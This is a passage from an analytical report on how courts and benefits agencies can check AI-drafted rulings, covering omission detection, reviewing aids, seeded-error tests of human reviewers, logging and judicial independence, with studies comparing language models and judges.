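### Asking a second AI what is missing

A second AI system could check the draft for omissions before the referee sees it, but simply asking whether anything is missing works badly. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open model, on correcting answer keys for a vocabulary task. The researchers had added two wrong entries to some keys and removed two right ones from others. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries, but the two smaller models restored only 10–15% of the missing ones. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that was already complete.

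Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in a task closer to legal review. They took transcripts of medical consultations with matching notes, and removed one known fact from each of 293 notes. One AI reviewer, asked whether a note was both faithful to the transcript and complete, flagged 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the question, combining eight answers and using software to improve the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

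The researchers got better results by replacing the open question with many narrow ones:

1. An AI model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the important facts.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how much each remaining one matters.
3. For each fact, a model checks whether the note contains it.
4. A rule decides which missing facts are serious enough to flag.

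This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt covering the same work caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If the same rates applied to an agency with 1,000 drafts, 100 of which omit something important, the four-step method would flag about 49 drafts, half of them correctly. The single prompt would flag about 93, 37 of them correctly.

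The four-step method catches fewer omissions than the single prompt, but it is probably more useful to a referee because it names the missing fact. The referee can then look for that fact in the file within a minute or so. The single prompt costs much less to run, but it gives only a score, so the referee has to work out what the problem is.

Both methods miss most omissions and fail when a fact missing from one part of the note appears in another. A draft ruling could easily have this fault, for instance if the background section mentions the cut in hours but the reasoning ignores it. The companion study, *One note in three* (2026), concludes that finding omissions remains mainly a human reviewer's job for now.

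These figures come from medicine and depend on the model and how much reasoning it is allowed. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems. When the researchers moved from their test notes to notes from commercial products, their thresholds for raising a flag no longer worked as before, so a court would have to recalibrate the method on its own files.

It would also have to define which facts matter. When two AI models graded the importance of medical details without written criteria, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Agreement was much higher with written criteria, although that result came from a different pair of models and partly different details. For an appeal about quitting a job, an agency might list any change to hours, pay or workplace, and any request the worker made to reverse it.

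### Aids that direct the reviewer to the gaps

Fox and colleagues' method also suggests that a human reviewer needs a list of specific things to look for, and that the list should come from the case file rather than the AI's draft.

The simplest aid is an index of uncited material, which software produces by listing everything in the file and removing what the draft cites. It should list individual documents and pages, because one exhibit may be a bundle. If the employer files a 14-page packet and the draft cites only page 3, an index of exhibits would omit all 14 pages. The index should also show each document's date, author and opening lines rather than rely on an AI description. The American Arbitration Association's July 2026 release notes list a fix for a fault that sometimes left exhibits without any description.

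A timeline can reveal contradictions that a finished draft hides. The same release gave the AI Arbitrator's timelines more detailed descriptions of dated evidence, with citations where applicable. A further step would be to mark conflicts, such as a manager's statement that hours never changed and a pay slip showing that they halved. The software should build the timeline from every dated document, because a timeline built only from the passages selected for the draft will have the same gaps as the draft.

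An AI system can also write the strongest case for the side that loses under the draft. Evidence that this helps reviewers is mixed. In the German experiment on illegal posts, arguments for several provisions helped people reject a wrong suggestion, but showing Google's fact-checkers two opposing cases made no clear difference. The AI can also only argue from evidence it has found, so if it never found the manager's email, its argument for the worker will not mention it either. The agency should therefore have the system search the uncited documents before writing the opposing case.

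Another aid is a short list of facts that would reverse the outcome. For the worker's appeal, one might be that the employer, not the claimant, reduced her hours. The referee then searches the file for evidence of that fact, instead of asking generally whether anything is missing. The same change helped the AI reviewers. The list may still omit a relevant legal exception, so it should start from the statute, not from the draft's reasoning.

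The parties are also well placed to correct errors, because they know their own evidence and have a strong reason to object. But in the American Arbitration Association's process, they can comment only on the AI Arbitrator's summaries, not on its analysis of the key issues or the draft award. If the summary includes a builder's photographs of defective drywall and the draft award omits them, the builder finds out only when the award is final and the arbitrator can no longer reopen the merits.

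An agency could give the parties a later chance to object. Before signing, the referee would send both sides the decisive findings and a list of the documents behind each one, and ask them to name any document that contradicts a finding. Having to name both a document and a finding would discourage the losing side from arguing the case again. This step would add several days, and the parties could often guess the result from the findings. It would also help some people much more than others. An employer's lawyer will probably answer in detail, while a claimant without a lawyer may not recognize which document matters. In cases like the Los Angeles debt claims, where few defendants respond, it would mostly help the company that is suing.

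| Aid | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of uncited documents and pages | An exhibit that the draft ignores | A document that the draft mentions but does not weigh | Indirect: listing facts first helped AI reviewers of medical notes |
| Timeline with conflicts marked | Documents that disagree about dates or amounts | Undated documents | Timelines are in use in the AI Arbitrator; marking the conflicts is a proposal |
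| Strongest case for the losing side | A neglected argument or legal rule | Evidence that the AI never found | Mixed results from experiments with similar displays |
| Facts that would reverse the outcome | A wrong assumption behind the result | An exception that nobody listed | Indirect, from the same medical research |
| Corrections by the parties | A misread claim or missing exhibit | Anything the AI omits after the parties comment | In use in the AI Arbitrator, with no published count of errors corrected |

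### How a memo's framing carries into a ruling

Judges faced much the same problem with human assistants long before AI. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado, gives the example of a bench memo, the document in which a law clerk prepares a case for the judge. The clerk reads the record, frames the issues, puts events in order and selects the legal authority. Dominguez Braswell writes that the clerk's early thinking "dissolves into the memo" and that her own reactions then dissolve into her feedback and research. Afterward, she could describe her general process but not identify every small choice that shaped the ruling.

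She thinks AI can hide these choices even more thoroughly, because it makes them in seconds and presents a polished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than invented citations. That seems right for a conscientious reviewer, who can look up a suspicious citation but has no similar way to check a framing.

Dominguez Braswell proposes that software pause at the choices most likely to affect the result. It would first ask the judge to frame the issue, then show that framing next to each party's. If the judge's wording closely follows one side's brief, the judge can consider whether the brief has replaced their own thinking. The software would also save the judge's first inclination for later comparison and flag facts the judge seems to assume without support in the record.

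She says these proposals need to be validated before courts assume they work. She warns that a badly designed pause could reinforce a first instinct instead of testing it. She also wants saved inclinations to have the same protection as a judge's private notes, which would limit how far a court could use them to monitor its judges.

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* reports on focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One said an assistant might prepare a chronology, but the judge would still go to the individual documents when writing the judgment. Another worried that judges who rely on AI would stop browsing through the papers, where "you come across something that doesn't fit". An index of uncited documents partly restores this browsing because it shows the judge material that nobody has selected as important.

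The judges also thought AI might help by reminding them of points they had overlooked. One observed that a person searching through material already has an answer in mind, which the AI has no access to. This is a good argument for letting AI search the file, but a weaker one for starting from an AI draft, because the reviewer then begins with the AI's answer in mind.

### A reviewing procedure

The steps below combine these aids with the earlier evidence on how people use AI advice. Experiments support some of the steps, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal.

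1. Read the claims and the dispute before opening the draft. This means the decision under appeal and each side's own statement. Write down the legal question in one sentence.
2. Note a provisional view on each disputed issue. "Unsure" is an acceptable answer. In the experiments with invented criminal cases, this step protected people's first judgment much better than their final one, so it cannot replace the later steps.
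3. Check the decisive findings against the record. These are the findings that would change the outcome if they were false. Read the page around each quotation, and ask whether the evidence is strong enough for the conclusion.
4. Look for what is absent. Go through the uncited documents, the losing side's main argument, and the current statute and controlling rulings.
5. Ask what would change the result. Write down one or two such facts and search the file for them, including in documents that the draft does cite.
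6. Write the reasons on the disputed issues in your own words, and answer the losing side's best point. The AI can still draft the background and procedural history.

The last step, writing a new paragraph that explains the finding without copying the draft, is the easiest to skip because the draft already contains usable reasons. Reviewers who try it will often notice when the evidence does not quite support the finding. The new paragraph also leaves some trace of the reviewer's own judgment, which an auditor would otherwise struggle to find.

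### The procedure on one unemployment appeal

Suppose the warehouse worker's file has 12 documents, and under state law a worker has good cause to quit if her employer substantially cut her hours and she asked for them back before leaving. The rule, the file and the times below are invented. The AI proposes refusing benefits, and the referee checks its draft line by line.

| Statement in the draft | Source | Result of the check |
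|---|---|---|
| She resigned on 20 March because she wanted "steadier work" | Her resignation letter | The date and quotation are accurate |
| Her hours fell from 38 to 19 a week from 2 March | Pay slips | The figures are accurate |
| She "declined Saturday shift" on 7 March | Shift log, page 3 of the employer's packet | The quotation is accurate |
| "Shifts remained available" | The employer's statement | The quotation is accurate |
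| She reduced her own hours and left without good cause | The four findings above | The conclusion seems to follow |

The draft passes, and it would also pass a check by software that searches the file for each quotation. But it never cites an email on page 11 of the same packet, in which the warehouse manager told the evening team on 26 February that everyone's hours would drop from 38 to 19 a week on 2 March.

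A referee who follows the procedure starts with the appeal form, where the worker wrote that the company had halved her hours. The employer's statement describes her departure as voluntary. The referee writes down the legal question, which is whether the employer substantially cut her hours and whether she asked for them back. This takes three minutes. The question already differs from the draft's main focus, which is whether she chose to leave. In another two minutes, the referee notes a provisional view: "Probably good cause if the employer made the cut. Unsure who did."

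The draft's decisive finding is that she reduced her own hours. The referee sees in the shift log that she declined one eight-hour shift. Her pay slips show that she lost 19 hours a week for three weeks, so the declined shift explains at most 8 of the 57 lost hours. The quotation is genuine, but it cannot support the finding. This check takes six minutes and shows that the draft is unreliable before the referee has seen the email.

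The index then lists seven uncited documents, including the email, and each takes about a minute to check. An index that listed only whole exhibits would have left out the email, because the draft cites another page of the same packet.

Reversing the draft now would be premature, because the law also requires her to have asked for the hours back. The referee searches the transcript for five minutes and finds that she testified that she asked on 9 March. The employer's witness agreed that she had asked and that the manager had refused. If she had never asked, denying her benefits would have been right, but for a different reason than the draft gave.

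The referee writes the new reasons in seven minutes: "The employer halved her hours on 2 March. The one shift she declined does not explain the loss. She asked for the hours back, and the manager refused. She therefore had good cause to leave." The whole review takes 30 minutes, the top of Nevada's estimate for reviewing a draft.

If the file held hundreds of uncited documents, the referee could not read them all and would first have to search for facts that would reverse the decision, using words such as "hours" and "schedule" and dates around 2 March. If neither side had filed the email, the only clue would be the mismatch between the shift log and the pay slips. The referee would then need to ask the employer why her hours fell, which is much easier at the hearing than after it.

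## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A signed ruling looks the same whether the referee found or missed a document like the manager's email, so an agency has to test its reviewers to learn how often they catch errors. A trial in Colorado shows how easily an agency could choose a test that makes an AI tool look better than it is.

### Colorado's trial of AI-drafted questions

When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator at Colorado's labor department sends them follow-up questions. Stanford's RegLab, a research group that works with government agencies, built a tool that helps write those questions but does not propose who should win (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). One language model suggests topics, such as an accusation of sleeping on the night shift. The adjudicator picks from these or adds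 instructions, a second model drafts the questions, and the adjudicator edits them.

Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, starting with one or the other at random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted partway through. Six quality-assurance staff and senior managers then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the agency had originally sent, or questions from the model alone.

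| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Adjudicators' opinions | All 8 found the tool useful, and 6 would use it regularly |
| Model alone against the original questions (90 comparisons) | Reviewers preferred the model's in 54% and the originals in 31% |
| Adjudicators without AI against the original questions (105 comparisons) | Reviewers preferred the new ones in 56% and the originals in 26% |
| Adjudicators with AI against adjudicators without it (750 comparisons) | No detectable difference in quality |
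| Average drafting time with and without AI | 4 seconds shorter with AI, which could easily be chance |

The second row is misleading on its own because, as the third row shows, adjudicators working without AI beat the original questions by at least as much as the model did. If the agency had compared only the new drafts with the old ones, it would have credited the tool with an improvement that people also achieved without it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, may have benefited from having no backlog and a tidier display of the file, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial. The data cannot separate these explanations. The model's lead over the original questions is also less certain than the paper's wording implies, because a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if the reviewers had no preference.

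The tool may have reduced differences between adjudicators. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their questions had been weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. That would matter to claimants, whose benefits should not depend on who handles the file. But the finding rests on two people, whom the researchers grouped together after they had used the tool, based on their survey answers. The agency could test it properly by giving the tool to a random half of its new staff.

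The Colorado trial did not find that the AI tool sped up unemployment decisions. Adjudicators disagreed about whether it saved time, and on complex claims, editing took up the time saved by the quick first draft. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, published by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, nevertheless suggests that "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions in Colorado" could help other states.

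An agency can use a satisfaction survey to learn whether staff will use a tool, and before-and-after figures to learn whether something changed. To learn whether the tool caused the change, it needs a comparison group that works without the tool during the same weeks, on similar cases and with the same display. Eight adjudicators are too few to rule out a modest benefit, so a larger agency should also recruit more people for its test.

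In Colorado's trial, adjudicators left only 22% of the model's drafts unedited, and blind reviewers preferred the edited versions to the model's own. This is good evidence that people read the drafts and improved them. But the trial did not measure how often adjudicators catch errors, because nobody planted bad questions to see whether they would be corrected. Nobody followed the claims to a decision either.

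### What each measure misses

Most agencies can collect the first five measures below from their existing systems. Only the last two involve finding wrong decisions that nobody appealed.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree with a system that makes mistakes | Whether the changes were right |
| Time on file | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | What the reviewer did in that time |
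| Pages opened | Decisive exhibits that nobody looked at | Whether the reviewer read the page or just clicked through |
| Edits to the draft | Drafts that nobody touched, or changes only to dates and spelling | Errors that survive in a heavily edited draft |
| Appeals | Mistakes that a party noticed and chose to fight | Wrong decisions that nobody appeals |
| Blind re-decision | Wrong rulings among ordinary cases | Mistakes that both people make |
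| Seeded errors | The catch rate | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

The override rate is more useful once the agency knows how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. This is right if there are enough cases. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are all correct is about 0.5%, so a referee who signs 50 unchanged has almost certainly missed an error. If only 2% are wrong, that chance is 36%, and the same record is very weak evidence that the referee missed anything.

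Review speed is also ambiguous, because a fast reviewer may be efficient or may have missed errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts checking the same AI draft. One spends 34 minutes and fixes two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. Judged on time alone, the second analyst would look better. Lijo therefore recommends reporting time saved together with the change in the share of finished work that contains an error, as judged by an independent auditor who doesn't know who used AI.

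Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, note that in some programs only people who were refused benefits can appeal, so higher tribunals rarely see cases where benefits were wrongly granted.

An agency that saves provisional decisions can also measure how referees respond to the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues looked only at cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. An agency could make the same calculation but would first have to establish the right answers.

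### A quality review that left reversals unchanged

A second layer of checking does not guarantee fewer errors. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans who were refused benefits, randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for extra review. Full-time staff attorneys looked for legal errors and wrote to the judge about any they found, so that the judge could correct the decision before it went out.

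Because decisions were selected for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed ones should have been alike in every other way. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, compared the two groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the next court reversed the decision or sent it back. Either the attorneys seldom raised the problems that the court cared about, or the judges did not fix them.

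SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a Stanford summary of the study, reports that the Board claimed an accuracy rate of 91–95%. Yet when the attorneys had found no error and the veteran appealed, the court still sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. That figure is not an error rate for all approved decisions, since appealed cases are not typical and the court often returns a case because the Board's explanation is inadequate, without finding that the veteran should have won.

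The program was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, so every error the attorneys recorded made the Board look worse. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by David Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the program to give its overseers "the appearance of accuracy". Ames had previously run the review office.

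Some of these problems continued. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Board still counted only errors it considered "undebatable". The Board reported 91.9% accuracy for one group of appeals in fiscal year 2022, and did not check whether judges corrected the errors its attorneys had found. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a page with later updates, the Board has asked judges since December 2024 to state whether they will correct each error, and now tracks how many say they will. This is an improvement, but a judge's stated intention to correct an error is weaker evidence than the corrected decision.

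The Board's attorneys were checking drafts written by people, and AI drafts may contain different kinds of errors. But an agency that adds a second reviewer can copy the Board's random selection to find out whether the second review changes anything. It should also keep the people who measure accuracy separate from the managers who are judged on the result.

### Deciding a sample again

In blind re-decision, a second referee decides a sampled case from the record, without seeing the AI's draft or the first referee's ruling. The agency compares the new decision with both. A small panel then examines any differences without knowing the source of each answer. The panel must be able to find more than one answer defensible, because two careful people can disagree about whether a worker had good cause to quit.

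Suppose an agency has a panel re-decide 100 randomly chosen appeals. The panel concludes that 10 of the AI's drafts were wrong and that the referees had corrected 5 of them, leaving 5 wrong rulings. The estimated error rate after review is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. To interpret this figure, the agency also needs to re-decide some cases that referees handled without AI.

Reviewers caught 5 of the 10 errors in this sample, or 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, which is too wide to be useful, because ordinary cases contain too few errors. Deciding even these 100 cases unaided would take 300 hours at Nevada's 2024 estimate of three hours each. Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors takes much less work because the agency knows in advance which drafts are wrong.

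### A seeded-error test with numbers

Suppose an agency gives its reviewers 30 drafts that each contain one planted error, mixed with 60 correct drafts. The reviewers catch 24 of the 30 errors, which is a measured catch rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 92%. If their true catch rate were 61%, they would still catch 24 or more in about one of every 40 tests. An agency that requires a catch rate of at least 70% should not treat this result as a pass, because the interval extends below 70%. Catching 50 of 60 planted errors would be just enough, because the lower end of the interval would be about 71%.

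Even if the referees miss none of the 30 errors, their true miss rate could still be about 10%, because at that rate they would have a 4% chance of a perfect score. Lijo gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) as the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with *k* checks without a failure. For 30 checks, this is 9.5%. The formula is approximately 3/*k*, so showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 seeded errors with no misses.

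These calculations treat each seeded error as an independent trial with the same chance of being caught. If one careless reviewer accounts for most of the misses, or some errors are much harder to catch than others, the real uncertainty is greater. An agency should spread the errors over many reviewers and files, and avoid ranking individual reviewers who have each seen only three errors.

The correct drafts in a test matter as much as the faulty ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. A team that rejects anything unusual could score well on such a test. The paper recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones and penalizing people who change them.

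| | Careful team | Suspicious team |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught, out of 30 | 24 (80%) | 27 (90%) |
| Correct drafts made wrong, out of 60 | 3 (5%) | 18 (30%) |
| Ability to tell right from wrong (*d′*) | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Wrong rulings after review, if 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong | 65 | 280 |

The suspicious team has the higher catch rate but would leave more than four times as many wrong rulings. The third row uses a measure from signal detection theory, *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*w*), where *z* converts the catch rate *c* and the wrongful-change rate *w* into positions on a bell curve. A team that guesses scores 0. The measure separates skill from a general readiness to reject drafts, so it is useful for comparing two displays or two kinds of training. It cannot be calculated when a rate is 0% or 100%, so testers add half a case to the number caught or wrongly changed and one case to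 the total.

Sixty correct drafts are still too few to show that review does more good than harm. By the break-even rule, a team that catches 80% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong must keep its wrongful-change rate below about 9%. The careful team's rate was 5%, but the confidence interval is about 1% to 14%, so the true rate could be above that limit. With 300 correct drafts and the same 5% result, the interval would shrink to about 3% to 8%, which is below the limit. The agency therefore needs to test reviewers on many more correct drafts than faulty ones.

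The errors planted to test reviewers need to include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The highest-scoring reviewer caught 71 errors, and together the reviewers caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but a test made up only of invented quotations and wrong dates would probably overstate how well they review. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the scores don't show which AI reviewer was best overall.

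Testers also need to find out why a reviewer missed an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether a clue was available and whether the person noticed it. If the decisive email never appeared in the referee's list of documents, the agency should fix the list. If the referee opened the email and signed anyway, the cause is more likely to be poor training, too little time or too much trust in the draft.

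### Planting errors without harming a claimant

The safest test uses copies of closed cases. Two experienced adjudicators first confirm the right outcome independently. The testers then change identifying details, plant one error in the draft and check that it would change the result. The error can be one the tool has made before, such as a citation to the wrong state's law or a missing exhibit. The test should run in a separate system that cannot send letters or stop payments.

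Before launch, the agency should have some referees decide the same cases without an AI draft. If they get more cases right than the referees who review the drafts, the agency has a reason not to launch, even if the catch rate is high.

After launch, referees may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so the agency can put a few copied cases into the ordinary queue, having told everyone that this will happen occasionally. The software must mark each copy in a way reviewers cannot see and block its release after signing. Someone also has to remove these cases from workload figures so that a slow, careful review does not count against the referee. The agency should never plant an error in a live claimant's draft, even if it plans to intercept the signed ruling, because a failed interception could cost the claimant a month's income and even a successful one delays the case.

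Too many planted errors will make reviewers more alert than usual. Lijo showed a version of this with AI reviewers, though that is only weak direct evidence about people. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. A live test should therefore keep errors about as rare as in ordinary work and collect results over several months.

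Testing referees with closed cases has a weakness in agencies like Nevada's, because a referee who receives a colleague's old case has no memory of the hearing. Testers can reduce this problem by having the referee first conduct a mock hearing, or at least listen to the recording. Otherwise, the test measures how well referees check cases from the paper file alone.

### What to log and when to stop

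The agency has to save the original draft, because it cannot tell from the signed ruling alone what the referee corrected. It should also save the version of the AI system, the referee's provisional view, the pages the referee opened, the time spent and every change to a finding or outcome. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper about AI research, suggests recording what kind of review each output received, whether AI helped with the review, when each defect was discovered and how serious it was. A benefits agency could record the same information to separate mistakes that referees caught from those that claimants found later.

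Different people need different parts of this information:

- Referees should see their own results, including the cases they got right.
- An independent quality team needs the full case-level data.
- Supervisors need team totals and staffing problems, but not individual catch rates.
- The vendor needs the faulty drafts, without claimants' or referees' names.
- The public should get the error rates, the sample sizes and the definition of an error.

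*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says quality staff should not face job consequences from the people whose work they check. It also warns agencies not to use quality data in ways that could improperly influence decisions or personnel matters.

An agency should set its thresholds before launch, so that they aren't chosen to excuse a bad result. The thresholds below are proposals, and an agency would choose stricter ones where a wrong ruling does more harm.

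| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The measured catch rate falls below the agency's minimum | Send fewer drafts, allow more time for each and repeat the test with more files |
| Review adds more errors than it removes | Stop using drafts for that kind of case until a new test shows an improvement |
| Reviewed AI drafts lead to more wrong rulings than unaided work | Return to unaided decisions |
| The same serious fault affects several claimants | Stop at once, find every affected ruling and correct it |
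| The agency has lost the logs or skipped the test | Do not extend the tool to more cases |

With small samples, the first threshold can raise false alarms or miss real problems. Slowing down after a single poor result is still sensible because it does little harm. Waiting for statistical certainty before acting on a serious fault would leave more claimants with wrong rulings.

### Does monitoring threaten judges' independence?

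Judges have good reason to distrust this kind of monitoring. In the early 1980s, the US Social Security Administration began a program called Bellmon Review, which at first singled out judges who granted disability benefits unusually often. Judges can tell from such targeting which decisions will attract attention, even without a direct order. The judges sued, and a federal court criticized the agency's "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". According to a 2021 report by Ho and colleagues, the lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the program.

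When GAO recommended that the Board of Veterans' Appeals study how consistently its judges decide cases, the Board similarly objected that judges should be free from pressure and that outcomes should vary with the facts. GAO accepted both points but replied that a study could reveal misunderstandings of the law without forcing judges to agree. Both arguments have merit. Ho and colleagues cite two Social Security judges in the same office, with the same kinds of claimants, who granted benefits 89% and 19% of the time. Independence alone is a poor explanation for a gap that large, but the figures do not show which judge was closer to the law.

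The objection is strongest when a court or agency counts how often each judge disagrees with the AI. Even if nobody uses the figure to decide promotions, a judge who stands out may start to agree more often, and the monitoring would cause the over-reliance it was supposed to detect. Courts should therefore avoid producing override rates for named judges. They can publish the rate for the whole court and study the AI's errors separately.

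Seeded tests on closed cases are much easier to defend, because they do not affect a live ruling and can use errors that no reasonable judge would accept, such as omitting an exhibit that reverses the facts. Blind re-decision falls in between. A court can reduce the risk by sampling cases at random, re-deciding them only after the ruling is final, and having judges rather than managers sit on the panel. The Social Security Administration's internal appeals body already chooses cases for quality review without regard to which judge decided them.

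Courts also need firm rules about who can see judges' test results. US law forbids agencies to rate the job performance of administrative law judges, who are protected because they decide cases involving the agency that employs them. A court could apply the same principle to all its judges by giving individual results only to the judge concerned and deleting the names after a fixed period. Saved provisional views need the stricter protection that Dominguez Braswell proposes. Under these rules, a court may learn that some of its judges sign drafts without reading them, but not which judges. It could still give every judge more time or stop using the drafts.

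## When a different arrangement is better than reviewing a draft

If tests show that referees miss most planted errors or spoil more good drafts than they correct bad ones, an agency can retrain them or give them more time, but it should also ask whether people should review AI drafts at all. It could keep the AI from proposing outcomes, make its leaders justify using the tool, have the AI check the referee's decision, or let the AI decide small cases alone.

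### Keeping AI out of the outcome

The legal case for a human judge rests mainly on the right to a fair trial. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, but its drafters in 1950 had no reason to specify a human one. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, Farooqui's article on the right to a human judge, argues that Article 6 implies this right. A court must genuinely consider each side's arguments and explain its decision, and Farooqui doubts that an AI can do this in the required sense. An AI also lacks a judge's independence because its developers control it.

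Farooqui cites support from the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which said in 2021 that judges should not be allowed to delegate any of their decision-making power to AI. A UN special rapporteur has also said that the right to an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge".

There are also practical reasons for judges to write their own decisions. A judge who starts without a draft has to open the record to write anything, whereas a reviewer can sign a finished draft without reading it. A judge who wrote the reasons also can't blame the software for them.

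Some courts also care about how judges' use of AI looks to the public. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) describes how a US appeals court reacted to a trial judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI in his work on an election case. The appeals court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not think judges outsource their work.

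The right Farooqui proposes would still allow a judge to carefully review an AI draft. It is satisfied if a human judge makes or supervises the final decision, and the article would allow AI tools under six conditions, including that a human has final authority and that the result can be contested. The right rules out a machine acting alone and, arguably, symbolic review. The European lawyers' position is stricter.

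Bans are also hard to enforce. Lawfare describes judges choosing between avoiding the most advanced AI, trying it through personal accounts on consumer terms, and relying on the AI included in their legal research software. If a court bans AI drafts but offers its judges no alternative, some may still use AI to draft, with unapproved tools and no logs.

The harder objection to keeping human judges is that they are biased too, and nobody can inspect their minds either. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* presents this argument for replacing them and replies that AI judging could make procedures seem less fair to people. That reply doesn't address whether humans or AI would decide more accurately.

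### Language models that followed the law more closely than judges

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. In the case, a woman was severely injured in a crash while her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. The judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap.

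The experiment had eight versions. The judge sat either in Wyoming, where a firm rule requires the law of the state where the crash happened, or in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to be the state where both the driver and the injured woman lived. They also varied where the crash happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic.

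GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52% of the time, or about 61% if each version counts equally. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges clearly favored the sympathetic party, but the judges seemed to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31% of their decisions, although it was the designers' answer in 46%.

These results do not show that GPT-5 is the better judge. An "error" here means a departure from the designers' answer, and Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer. A judge who chose the other state may have used discretion the law allows. Some judges may have stretched the standard to avoid an award they considered unjust. Others made a plain mistake about where the parties lived, but they had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

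The experiment also did not test much of what a benefits referee does. The judges and GPT-5 all received written findings of fact, so none of them had to decide whether to believe a witness or notice a missing exhibit. GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it can apply a stated rule to settled facts, but little evidence that it can tell whether the warehouse worker or her manager is telling the truth.

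*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o, an older model, decided a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges and a group of law students had also decided. When precedent favored upholding the conviction of a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld it every time, compared with about 91% of students and 40% of judges. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o was the worse judge because it decided more like the students, and few people think students judge better than professionals. This inference is weak, because students could be better at following precedent and worse at the rest of the job.

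Results vary widely between models. In the car crash case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79% and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's standard every time but never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. A court using it would have made the same mistake in every Wyoming case. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with models from late 2026. Newer models could not beat 100%, so testing them on a case with disputed facts would be more informative.

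When a question has no settled answer, choosing a model can amount to choosing a legal policy. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a better deal if the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving advice rather than deciding cases, but an agency that switched models could get different results even if its rules stayed the same.

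The experiments also raise a problem for measuring human review. If a reviewer changes a correct draft to avoid a harsh result, a seeded test counts the change as wrong, though some lawyers would call it good judging. Before scoring its reviewers, the agency has to decide how much discretion they have.

### Making the institution justify the tool

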